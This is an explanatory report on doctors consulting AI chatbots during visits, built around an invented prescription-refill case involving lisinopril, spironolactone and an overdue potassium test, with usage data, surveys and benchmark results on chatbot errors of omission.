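# AI chatbots as doctors' decision aids during visits, and the checks a prescription refill needs

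## Refills, prescribers and the chatbots they consult

Many doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians now consult an AI chatbot while a patient is in the room. Some use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others use a product for clinicians only, such as OpenEvidence. They ask about doses, side effects, tests and choices between treatments, but the clinician still makes the decision and signs for it. A prescription refill, which is a further supply of a drug the patient already takes, is among the most ordinary of these decisions. Although a refill starts no new drug, somebody has to look up facts that affect its safety and may have changed since the last supply, such as kidney function or the patient's other drugs.

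### The potassium case

The following case is invented. A 71-year-old sees a doctor about knee pain. Near the end of the visit, the patient mentions running low on two blood pressure tablets, lisinopril 20 mg and spironolactone 25 mg, both taken once a day. The doctor did not start either drug and wants to be sure of the doses, so asks a chatbot whether these are usual daily doses for high blood pressure at 71. The chatbot correctly answers yes. The doctor signs for another year's supply of both and returns to the knee pain.

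The patient's last potassium test was 14 months ago. Lisinopril and spironolactone both reduce the amount of potassium that the kidneys excrete, and together they can raise the level in the blood far enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes without any warning symptom. The danger grows as kidney function declines. This patient's potassium may be perfectly normal; the trouble is that nobody in the room knows. A check is missing, in the plain sense of looking up or asking for a particular fact before deciding, and yet no sentence in the chatbot's answer is false. (A real chatbot might well bring up potassium on seeing both drug names. The case supposes an answer that keeps to the question.)

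### From request to pharmacy counter

People use "refill" for two different events. A prescription for 30 tablets with three refills lets the pharmacy supply the drug four times, 120 tablets in all. According to Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, a technical guide from the company behind the main US network for electronic prescriptions, the pharmacy doesn't need to send the prescriber an electronic message while any of those refills remain, but must ask for further authorisation once they run out. That new authorisation is a renewal, and a clinician must decide whether to grant it. The doctor in the potassium case signed a renewal. If it covers a year and nobody orders a blood test in the meantime, the latest potassium result will be 26 months old at the next renewal.

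A renewal can begin in the examination room, but often the pharmacy starts it by sending an electronic request. The practice's software receives the request and matches it to a patient. *Refill request received by phone or by fax before e-prescribing*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists both steps as automatic. The request then waits in a clinician's electronic in-basket. The clinician can approve it, approve it with a different number of refills, deny it, replace it with an altered prescription or mark it as pending. Surescripts forbids software from responding before the recipient has had the chance to review the request, except for a few automatic denials, such as when the patient has died. The rule ensures that a person can review the request, but it doesn't govern what that person looks at.

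If the prescriber is away, a colleague who may never have met the patient answers the refill request, either as the prescriber's authorised agent or as the new prescriber. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state body that supervises AI pilots, describes covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent laboratory results or vital signs. The Office had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that an AI renewal service should not have to meet a stricter standard than ordinary practice. It concedes that precise national data on the depth of review are limited.

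Better evidence comes from the Mayo Clinic. Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, report that renewal requests for blood pressure drugs used to reach primary care clinicians there without the patient's latest blood pressure, latest visit or laboratory results. Clinicians had to look these up in the electronic health record. In 2022 two practices added a panel beneath each request that showed a green tick for each item that was up to date and a red cross for each that wasn't. Blood pressure readings counted as up to date for 24 months and laboratory results for 12 months. Of 19,968 requests, 46% had everything up to date, and clinicians approved 90%.

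By a rough calculation from those two percentages, clinicians approved at least 8,717 requests that failed, or about four in five of the failures. That minimum assumes they approved every request that passed. Some may have ordered the missing test as they approved, and sometimes the missing item was a blood pressure reading rather than a blood test. Still, a red cross evidently stopped few renewals. A 14-month-old potassium result would fall outside the panel's 12-month limit, but the panel appeared only on requests from pharmacies, so it would not appear when a patient asks in person.

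Time pressure and poor records may explain why a conscientious doctor would approve a refill without looking. In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) observed five physicians renewing prescriptions at a Finnish health centre and held group discussions with seven others. The physicians wanted to treat renewal as a decision about therapy, but with many requests and little time, it became a technical task. Each patient's information was scattered across several databases. The medication list was rarely current, because drugs prescribed by other clinics were not added automatically, and patients could not add information to an electronic request. The study covered only twelve physicians in one municipality, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but their account fits the Mayo figures well.

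Prescribing software adds a rule-based alert, a fixed warning triggered by a coded condition. At the Finnish centre, the software compared the drug being renewed with the patient's medication list and warned of interactions. The physicians generally found this useful but complained that most warnings had little clinical significance. The alert also depends on the list being complete, so if a cardiologist elsewhere started the spironolactone and nobody added it, no warning appears. Even when an interaction warning does appear, it does not show when the patient last had a potassium test.

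The pharmacist reviews a prescription last, with different information from those earlier in the process. The Florida Administrative Code's *Prospective Drug Use Review* requires pharmacists to review each new and refill prescription for problems including drug interactions, wrong doses, allergies and conflicts with the patient's diseases. Its list does not include laboratory tests, and neither does the list of problems that federal law requires pharmacists to screen for before they supply Medicaid patients, as described in Rhode Island EOHHS's *Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Program*.

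A pharmacist who has supplied both of the 71-year-old's drugs can see them in the dispensing record, but normally cannot see the potassium result. US pharmacies generally lack health records and laboratory results and depend on a phone call or the patient for that information, according to The Sequoia Project's *Bridging the Gap*. Finland has a national repository of patient data, but Oravainen and colleagues note that community pharmacists cannot open it. In the study *Identifying patient data that should be available in community pharmacies*, 17 of the 19 panel members wanted pharmacists to see a test's result, its date and whether it met the treatment goal.

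The pharmacist is well placed to notice the two drugs but cannot see the test, and nothing prompts the doctor, who can see it, to look for it. Neither has a record of what the patient buys without a prescription. Someone with a sore knee may well be taking ibuprofen, which can raise potassium further, and the only way to find out is to ask the patient.

When the prescriber cannot be reached, most US states let a pharmacist supply a limited emergency refill based on the patient's dispensing history. In Utah, that means a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, according to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

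### How a chatbot produces an answer

Each of these chatbots uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text "The usual starting dose of lisinopril for high blood pressure is", the model computes a probability for each possible next token. "10" gets a high probability because many similar sentences in the training text continue that way. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

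According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a base model has no built-in way to verify truth and no access to anything outside its training data. Finished products add web search, file reading and other tools. For a refill, an LLM can produce the general sentence "check potassium regularly" if the question makes that sentence likely, but it can't give the date of the patient's last test unless someone types it in or connects the record.

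Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, suggest that the same mechanism explains why models tend to give textbook answers even when a patient is unusual. The idea is plausible, but it deserves some caution because they obtained it by prompting an LLM for explanations and present it as a hypothesis.

A clinical evidence tool puts a literature search in front of the model. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe it in three stages:

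1. The builders choose documents such as guidelines and journal articles, cut them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and fetches the passages that lie closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|) for a question vector q and a passage vector p, which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
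3. The system adds the best passages to the question, and the LLM writes an answer from the combined text.

Retrieval gives the doctor sources to open and lets developers add new guidelines without retraining the model. But the search starts from what the doctor typed, so a question about dose will mostly fetch passages about dose.

The search can also fail to find the evidence an answer needs. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge the process on 200 questions, with 16 passages for each. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and all 16 together supported just a third of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. Answers were slightly less complete with retrieval than without it. The study used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both well behind the current generation, and a standard research search engine, so its percentages are a poor guide to any product on sale in late 2026.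 Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before the search improved results on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that the quality of answers depends heavily on how carefully a company builds the search.

### What each kind of product knows about the patient

For a refill, the most useful way to sort these products is by the patient information that reaches them.

| Product | Where its answers come from | What it has about the patient | The 14-month-old potassium test |
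|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Training text, often with web search | Whatever the user types or uploads | Absent unless the doctor supplies it |
| Clinical evidence tool | Medical literature and guidelines, with citations | Usually a few typed details | Absent unless the doctor supplies it |
| Assistant built into the health record | The patient's record | Notes, results and drug lists on file | Within reach, if the record holds it |

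OpenEvidence searches journals, guidelines and clinical databases, and its maker says nearly two-thirds of US physicians used it in a single month. Doctors vary in how much patient information they type into chatbots. Mint, citing an NBC News report, describes physicians who enter a patient's age, sex and medical history but leave out names. It also reports that one hospital system, MaineHealth, advises its doctors to enter no protected health information. Doctors told Ruprecht, in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, that some doctors were entering patient information into chatbots their employers had not approved because it produced more tailored answers. Leaving out facts to protect privacy has a clinical drawback, since the answer cannot take them into account.

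An assistant inside the record avoids the retyping. Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records, has one called Art that summarises the record before a visit (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). In Epic's own survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other organisations' notes had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. Penn Medicine built its own equivalent, *Chart Hero*, a chat assistant that gathers facts from across the record. In the potassium case, though, access to the record isn't enough, because the summary also has to include the test date or the doctor has to ask for it.

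The boundaries between the three kinds are shifting, and the brand name no longer shows which kind a doctor is using. In March, Mount Sinai (2026) made OpenEvidence available inside its Epic records, with answers that draw on literature and guidelines. Two months later, Cedars-Sinai also linked the tool to patient data, including medications, allergies and other conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. Since September, hospitals that subscribe to ChatGPT for Healthcare have been able to let it read authorised Epic records, including laboratory results, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). Individual accounts do not get this connection. Two doctors in neighbouring clinics could therefore ask "ChatGPT" the same question when only one of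 them has a version that can read the patient's potassium result.

### Decision aids, note-takers and systems that decide alone

In this context, a decision aid gives a clinician information or advice relevant to a decision about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. (The term also covers leaflets and videos that help patients choose between treatments.) The chatbot in the potassium case is a decision aid even though the doctor asked only about a dose, because its answer helped the doctor decide whether to sign.

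Unlike a chatbot that a doctor consults, note-taking software listens to the visit and drafts the record of it. But the two functions can overlap. Epic describes a charting feature that also queues up orders from the conversation. If a patient mentions needing more lisinopril and a refill order appears on the screen, ready to sign, the software has in effect suggested a refill without the doctor asking.

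Systems at the other end are meant to decide alone. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented a programme in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The programme covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that doctors were still reviewing the system's work after five months, so it was not yet deciding alone.

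The programme's drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so it should avoid the potassium problem. But in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed requiring a basic metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes potassium, within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic already on the list.

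## What clinicians ask chatbots, and how often

The best evidence on what clinicians ask comes from the logs of one product, OpenEvidence. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions from 952,008 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The medical journal *JAMA* published their study on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School, which helped lead the work, reported in its announcement, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management and 13.9% were about diagnosis.

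### What the logs count

From January 2024 to June 2026, the period the logs cover, the number of clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average user's monthly questions rose from 18 to 39.5 (Yesil 2026, *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*). The growth multiple means little because the product had hardly any users at the start. The share of users who asked again the following month is a better sign of habit. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that this share rose from about 70% in early 2024 to 90% in 2026.

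The average OpenEvidence user asks 39.5 questions a month, or about two per working day. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is roughly one question for every ten patients. If some questions are follow-ups, they concern even fewer patients. Use surely varies widely, but the average suggests that doctors still don't consult OpenEvidence for most visits.

Multiplying the June figures gives about 28 million questions for that month. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), an Italian newspaper article that draws on the Financial Times, reports a higher number, more than 42 million in a recent month, which Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* attributes to the company. Use may have grown by half since June. The company may also be counting people the study left out, such as users in other countries.

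The counts of doctors don't match either. In May, Mint relayed a figure of roughly 650,000 US physicians, which fits the company's claim of "nearly 65%" if the country has about a million. The *JAMA* study found that 556,200 physicians had used the product at least once in two and a half years, or about 56% of a million. The study may have excluded some accounts, so this doesn't prove the company wrong, but the lower number is safer to use.

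OpenEvidence supplied the data, with identifying details removed, and three of the study's authors work for the company. The study had federal funding and none from OpenEvidence. Jeannot (2026), a Swiss physician, notes in *OpenEvidence* that the JAMA Network also licenses its content to the company. These ties matter less because the study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or how they affected patients, but readers still have to trust the company's records for the basic counts.

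### Questions about drugs

The researchers had a large language model sort the questions by purpose and topic. The model classified a sample of 38.8 million, about one question in seven, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. Chance hardly affects the percentages in a sample that large, but the sorting is more doubtful because many clinical questions would fit more than one label.

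None of the accounts from Arab48, TechTarget and Harvard gives a total for medication questions. Arab48 lists choosing a drug, adjusting its dose and reviewing its safety among the treatment questions, but TechTarget also describes a separate category for medication information, which was most common among psychiatrists. The 33.1% is not a total for medication, because some treatment questions have nothing to do with drugs and some drug questions are in the other category. The dose question in the potassium case could have been counted in either category.

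There is no count of questions about refills. It would be hard to produce one from logs, because they record the question but not the decision that prompted it. A doctor about to sign a prescription for a year's supply of spironolactone may type the same words as a student revising for an exam.

Smaller studies give some idea of the wording behind the categories. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany told interviewers that they asked about dosing, alternative treatments and how drugs compare. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent thought that many physicians had probably already used AI informally to check a drug interaction they couldn't remember. Feng and colleagues (2026) released a set of real questions as a public benchmark in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical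 AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, so other researchers can now read some of them in full.

The German trainees mentioned diagnosis most often. This and the logs can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because interviews and surveys measure how many people ever use a chatbot for a task, while logs count every question. If a doctor asks for help with one puzzling diagnosis and looks up ten drug doses each month, a survey will record one user for each task, but the log will show ten times as many questions about doses. People may also remember the puzzling case better than the routine look-ups. Logs are therefore better for estimating how often chatbots get small questions like those a refill raises.

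Some users move beyond looking up facts. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, told The New York Times that he began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". This matters for refills because a doctor who talks through the whole case will probably tell the chatbot more about the patient than one who asks for a dose.

### Who asks, and outside which field

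Younger doctors ask far more questions than older ones. Physicians within ten years of leaving medical school sent 61.8% of physicians' questions in the *JAMA* study, and those with 20 or more years of experience sent 16.5%, according to TechTarget. Yesil reports that the younger group's use was 2.54 times its share of the workforce. Most of that gap seems to come from differences in how many doctors use the product. The gap is much smaller among clinicians who use it, with those under ten years in practice asking 43.4 questions a month and those with 20 or more asking 29.9.

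Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who write many prescriptions in US primary care, ask more questions than physicians do, at 44.5 a month per active user compared with 37.1. The mix of topics is similar to that of physicians. Of nurse practitioners' questions, 34.3% were about treatment and management and 17.3% were about diagnosis.

Cancer and blood specialists were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, at twice their share of the workforce, followed by internal medicine at 1.88 times and family medicine at 1.80. Radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons and ophthalmologists were each at about a quarter of their share. Internal medicine and family medicine doctors also manage most long-term blood pressure prescriptions, so the people who handle refills are well represented among users.

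Many questions fall outside the doctor's own specialty. The share ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70% and anaesthesiologists at 73%. Jeannot argues that doctors therefore often consult AI on topics where its answers are hardest for them to check. The data on what doctors were looking for give his argument some support. Within their own field they mostly searched for studies and guidelines, and outside it they mostly wanted information about diseases and drugs.

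The 88% needs careful interpretation, though. Emergency physicians treat heart attacks, overdoses and broken bones every week, but a classifier that sorts questions by topic will assign most questions about them to cardiology, toxicology or orthopaedics. A question can therefore be labelled as outside a physician's specialty and still be about their ordinary work. The surgeons' figure is easier to take at face value. A surgeon who asks whether a patient can stay on a blood pressure drug is asking about a treatment that somebody else probably started, as was the doctor in the potassium case.

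### Why the surveys give different numbers

Surveys ask doctors about AI in general, and the results depend heavily on what each survey counts as AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) ran from mid-January to early February and drew 1,692 US physicians, of whom 1,342 answered the question about use. The association's headline figure is that 81% use AI professionally, but this includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% named at least one use, and that figure is the better estimate.

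Even that includes doctors whose only AI is a program that drafts their notes. Separating the uses changes the picture considerably:

| Use that physicians reported | Kind of work | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | Clinical knowledge | 13% | 39% |
| Assistive diagnosis | Clinical knowledge | 12% | 17% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | Paperwork | 20% | 30% |
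| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | Paperwork | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | Paperwork | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | Paperwork | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | Communication | 14% | 18% |

Physicians could choose several uses, so the two clinical rows overlap by an unknown amount. Somewhere between 39% and 56% reported at least one of them. Neither row mentions choosing or dosing a drug, and a doctor who looks up a dose in OpenEvidence might tick the first row or might not think of it as a "summary of research" at all. (A chart summary counts as paperwork here, but it can also tell a doctor when the last potassium test was.)

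The 39% is well below the nearly 65% that OpenEvidence claimed a few months later. Growth can account for some of the gap. The samples also differ, since half of the association's respondents had been in practice for 20 years or more, and in the *JAMA* logs doctors with that much experience use the product least. The association also asked which uses doctors "currently incorporate" into their practice, and a doctor who asks only an occasional question might reasonably answer "none".

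In the UK, the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners surveyed 2,108 family doctors in 2025. Only 28% said they used AI at work, most commonly to write notes. The gap between this figure and the American 72% reflects different doctors, an earlier date and different questions, so it is weak evidence of how British and American doctors differ in their willingness to ask a chatbot about a drug.

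Hospital clinicians in Atlanta showed nearly the opposite pattern, with clinical questions the most common. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed the physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants caring for inpatients at one large teaching hospital. Of 70 people, 54 replied, and 36 of those used AI in clinical work. Of those users, 32 asked miscellaneous clinical questions, such as about a drug's rare side effects, 31 asked about tests or treatment options, and 31 asked for possible diagnoses.

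Part of the contrast arises because the surveys asked about different tasks, and each found a lot of what it asked about. The questionnaire offered five tasks, four of them clinical. Writing notes was not on the list, so a respondent could report it only by typing it in, and one did. The American Medical Association's survey listed 17 uses, many of them paperwork.

Frequency is even harder to measure. Of the 36 users in Atlanta, 20 said they used AI for tests or treatment options "rarely", which the survey defined as up to 25% of the time. Bagla and colleagues concede that respondents may have interpreted this percentage in two ways. A respondent who consults AI for a quarter of all patients would give the same answer as one who consults it for a quarter of difficult patients, although the first asks many more questions.

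### Tools that the hospital has not approved

The Atlanta survey is also the clearest evidence on unapproved use, because the hospital had neither endorsed nor installed any AI product for these tasks. All 36 users, two-thirds of those who replied, had adopted one on their own. Bagla and colleagues think that share is probably too high. If none of the 16 people who didn't reply used AI, the true share would be 51%.

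Although the hospital had not approved the products, its network blocked none of them, and nobody had told staff to avoid them. Still, of the 18 people who didn't use AI, seven said one reason was that the hospital had not endorsed it or made it available in its systems. Fourteen preferred other resources such as PubMed, the public index of medical research.

Avvenire reports that NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence after its clinicians were already using it. A tool that counts as unapproved in one year's survey may therefore be approved by the next.

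The rate of unapproved use across the United States is unknown. A survey of 54 respondents at one hospital can't establish a national rate. The American Medical Association's report gives the share of doctors who worry about privacy with tools from outside their institution, but not the share who use them. The *JAMA* study doesn't separate clinicians whose employer provides OpenEvidence from those who signed up themselves.

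### General-purpose chatbots

There is no equivalent of the *JAMA* study for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. One reason may be that it is harder to tell which of their users are clinicians. OpenEvidence checks a professional identification number before it gives clinicians full access, so the company knows who is asking. Anyone can open an ordinary ChatGPT account, and a doctor's question about spironolactone is mixed in with similar ones from patients, carers and students.

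In the available US evidence, general-purpose chatbots are less popular than OpenEvidence, but estimates of the gap vary. In an Atlanta survey, 28 people named OpenEvidence as the product they used most, four named ChatGPT, and one each named Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The survey allowed only one answer, so it did not capture the use of ChatGPT as a second choice.

A company press release suggests a much smaller gap in use between OpenEvidence and general-purpose chatbots. OpenEvidence (2026) describes a randomised study by researchers from Stanford and Harvard in which 101 US physicians worked through clinical cases. In the arm where physicians could use any resource, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI products together in 19.8%. The company presented this as a victory and is not a neutral source, but the 19.8% is a useful upper estimate for general-purpose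 chatbots because it includes every other outside AI product. In more than half of the responses, the physicians apparently used no outside chatbot. These were test cases, and doctors might behave differently with patients waiting.

Outside the United States, the order reverses. The German trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference work, and only occasionally mentioned OpenEvidence. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Bangladeshi Doctors*, a pilot survey of 58 doctors, 54 used ChatGPT, seven used Claude and five used Gemini. Both groups are small and consist largely or wholly of trainees, so the figures won't carry over to other doctors. But the reversal is believable, because OpenEvidence targets American clinicians and withdrew from the European Union and the UK this year. If a British family doctor asks a chatbot about a dose, it is now more likely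 to be a general-purpose one.

Some doctors use these products despite finding mistakes in them. One Korean psychiatrist who paid for ChatGPT and asked it about medicines found it useful in outpatient work, but said that even serious errors were "often noticeable". This is one person's experience, and it covers only the errors the psychiatrist noticed.

### With the patient in the room

Nobody has published a count of how often clinicians consult a chatbot while the patient is present. The logs record questions but not where the doctor was, and the American and Atlanta surveys covered the tasks chatbots were used for but not when they were used. A question about a patient might come before the visit, during it, or in the evening when the doctor is finishing notes.

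Doctors in several specialties told NBC News that they had used OpenEvidence while seeing patients, according to Mint. One asked whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication. Another used it to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray. The first doctor already had an abnormal result to explain, unlike the doctor in the invented refill case.

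The company says physicians used OpenEvidence in almost 27 million "clinical encounters" in April 2026, but it probably counts each question or conversation as an encounter, rather than each patient visit. The *JAMA* figures imply about 28 million questions in June from all clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If each encounter were a separate visit, physicians would have had to ask about a different patient nearly every time, with hardly any follow-up questions, general reading or exam preparation.

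A hospital that has put OpenEvidence inside its medical records system, as Mount Sinai has, could in principle estimate how often doctors ask it questions during visits by matching the time of each question to the appointment schedule. The data would still not include questions doctors ask on their personal phones.

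## Errors of omission: correct answers that leave out a necessary check

An error of commission is doing or recommending something wrong or harmful, such as a chatbot telling the doctor to add a potassium supplement for the 71-year-old on lisinopril and spironolactone. An error of omission is failing to do or recommend something the patient needed, such as an overdue potassium test. A doctor can find an error of commission by reading the answer critically, but finding an omission is harder because the doctor must already know what the answer should have contained.

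Chatbots also invent facts. A chatbot with no access to the record might write that the patient's potassium was normal last month. The doctor could catch this by checking the results, but until then it would also hide the chatbot's failure to recommend a potassium test, since a recent normal result is a good reason not to order one. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded answers about cancer patients by marking each required item as met, wrong or omitted, and separately marking whether the answer made claims that the patient's record did not support.

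A fluent answer that leaves out one check is harder for a doctor to catch than a refusal, because a refusal makes it obvious that the doctor needs to look elsewhere.

### Whether the model erred in the potassium case

Whether an omission counts as an error depends partly on what the doctor asked. Suppose the doctor had asked whether it was safe to renew both drugs for a year, and the model's answer covered the doses, dizziness and the blood pressure target but not potassium. That omission would be an error because the question was about safety and named both drugs, and raised potassium is a well-known risk of taking them together. It would still be an error if the patient's potassium later turned out to be normal.

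Suppose the answer to the same question included the advice to "monitor potassium and kidney function", and the doctor agreed, signed and never opened the results. The omission was the doctor's, since the answer contained the check, but the wording was partly to blame because "monitor" can mean a test next spring. "Look up the date of the last potassium result before you sign" would make clear what to do now. A chatbot can prompt the doctor for that date even without access to the record.

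In the original case, the chatbot's "yes" was a correct and complete answer to a question about doses alone. Nobody expects a printed dosing table to mention the patient's blood tests, but some doctors use chatbots more like a colleague, and a colleague who heard both drug names and replied only "yes" would seem careless. On balance the omission was minor, because the doctor chose the narrow question, though a sentence about potassium would have been easy to add. If chatbots added every possible warning to every answer about doses, doctors might tire of the warnings, much as the Finnish physicians complained about interaction warnings.

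Zhang and colleagues gave 30 models the same cases and graded the answers against the same criteria, but worded each request in three ways: as a broad question, a focused task or a detailed checklist. The broad question lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models compared with the focused task, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one example, the answer to the broad question left out a biopsy, a search for distant spread and routine blood tests, which the answer to the focused task had included.

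The checklist raised the quality of decisions in 28 of the 30 models, although the median gain was only 2.2 points. It also led to more claims that the record did not support, again in 28 models. The experiment doesn't exactly match the potassium case, where the dose question was too narrow rather than too broad, but it does suggest that models tend to cover what they are asked about. That is little help to a doctor who has forgotten about potassium and so won't ask about it.

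### How NOHARM counts a missing step

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to count both kinds of error. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the patient's record. Physicians selected cases from ten specialties, including cardiology and nephrology, and changed details such as ages and test values to protect patients' identities. Specialists then approved each case and its recommendations, after adding missing details or making small corrections in 61% of them. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten for each specialty.

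Eight language models then generated 17,278 actions, both good and bad, that a doctor might take in these cases. Merging the duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Each action is specific, such as ordering a particular blood test, starting a drug at a stated dose or sending the patient to the emergency department.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so an answer that leaves it out contains an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so an answer that recommends it contains an error of commission. Actions scored from 4 to 6 are uncertain, so including or omitting them is not an error. The potential harm from an error is severe for actions scored 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7.

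An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level. For example, if two physicians gave an overdue potassium test a 9 and the third gave it an 8, leaving out the test would count as a moderate error. This rule makes the count of severe errors conservative.

The model under test reads a case and writes a free-text plan. A second language model breaks the plan into separate actions and matches them to the list, and a third corrects the matching. Wu and colleagues compared this automatic grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgements, using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

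### How often the omissions were severe

The current version of the paper reports on 20 general and medical language models and four clinical evidence tools. Depending on the system, a doctor who followed the plan exactly would have risked severe harm to the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. (The same paper contains the trial of 101 physicians from which OpenEvidence drew its usage figures, and tests of models that review each other's plans.)

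Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so in those cases all three experts saw a severe risk in leaving out at least one particular action. In the other 63%, no omission could count as severe. The weakest model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 24.6% of cases, about two-thirds the rate for doing nothing.

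Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages are not rates of injury to real patients. The cases were puzzling enough for a primary care doctor to want a specialist's opinion, so the results may not apply to simpler visits, including most refills. But each NOHARM case includes a clinical history and a request for advice, while a doctor renewing a prescription may type only one line.

The method is somewhat biased towards finding omissions. It compares each answer with a list of actions pooled from eight models, which no single model wrote. A 200-word answer also has room for only a few wrong recommendations but can leave out dozens of right ones. This bias matters less for the severe errors, because an omission counts as severe only if three experts agreed that the step was dangerous to skip.

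Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method. They drew on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, and graded answers at six stages of care. Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the two were almost equal. The balance varied greatly with the task, as these rates for clinical decisions across all 30 models show:

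| Stage of care | Required decision omitted | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging the cancer | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging requires a definite classification, so a model nearly always gives one and is often wrong. Initial tests and follow-up require a list of things to do, and models rarely include anything wrong but often leave something out. Reviewing a refill is more like follow-up, because the drug is usually right and the danger is that nobody thinks of a necessary test or question. The contrast between the tasks probably applies to blood pressure tablets, but the percentages don't, because the study covers one cancer at two centres.

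### A worked example of the score

NOHARM's main score combines precision, the share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer contains. Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall.

Suppose the doctor in the potassium case asks for a full plan, and three experts have rated five possible actions. The scores are invented, but the weights (1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe) are from NOHARM.

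| Possible action | Experts' score | Weight | In the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check potassium and kidney function before renewing | 9 | 24 | No |
| Ask about ibuprofen and similar painkillers | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Measure blood pressure | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Suggest blood pressure readings at home | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Order a chest X-ray | 3 | 1 | Yes |

If every action counted equally, the answer would score a respectable-looking 75% on both precision and recall. Three of its four recommendations are appropriate, and it includes three of the four appropriate actions.

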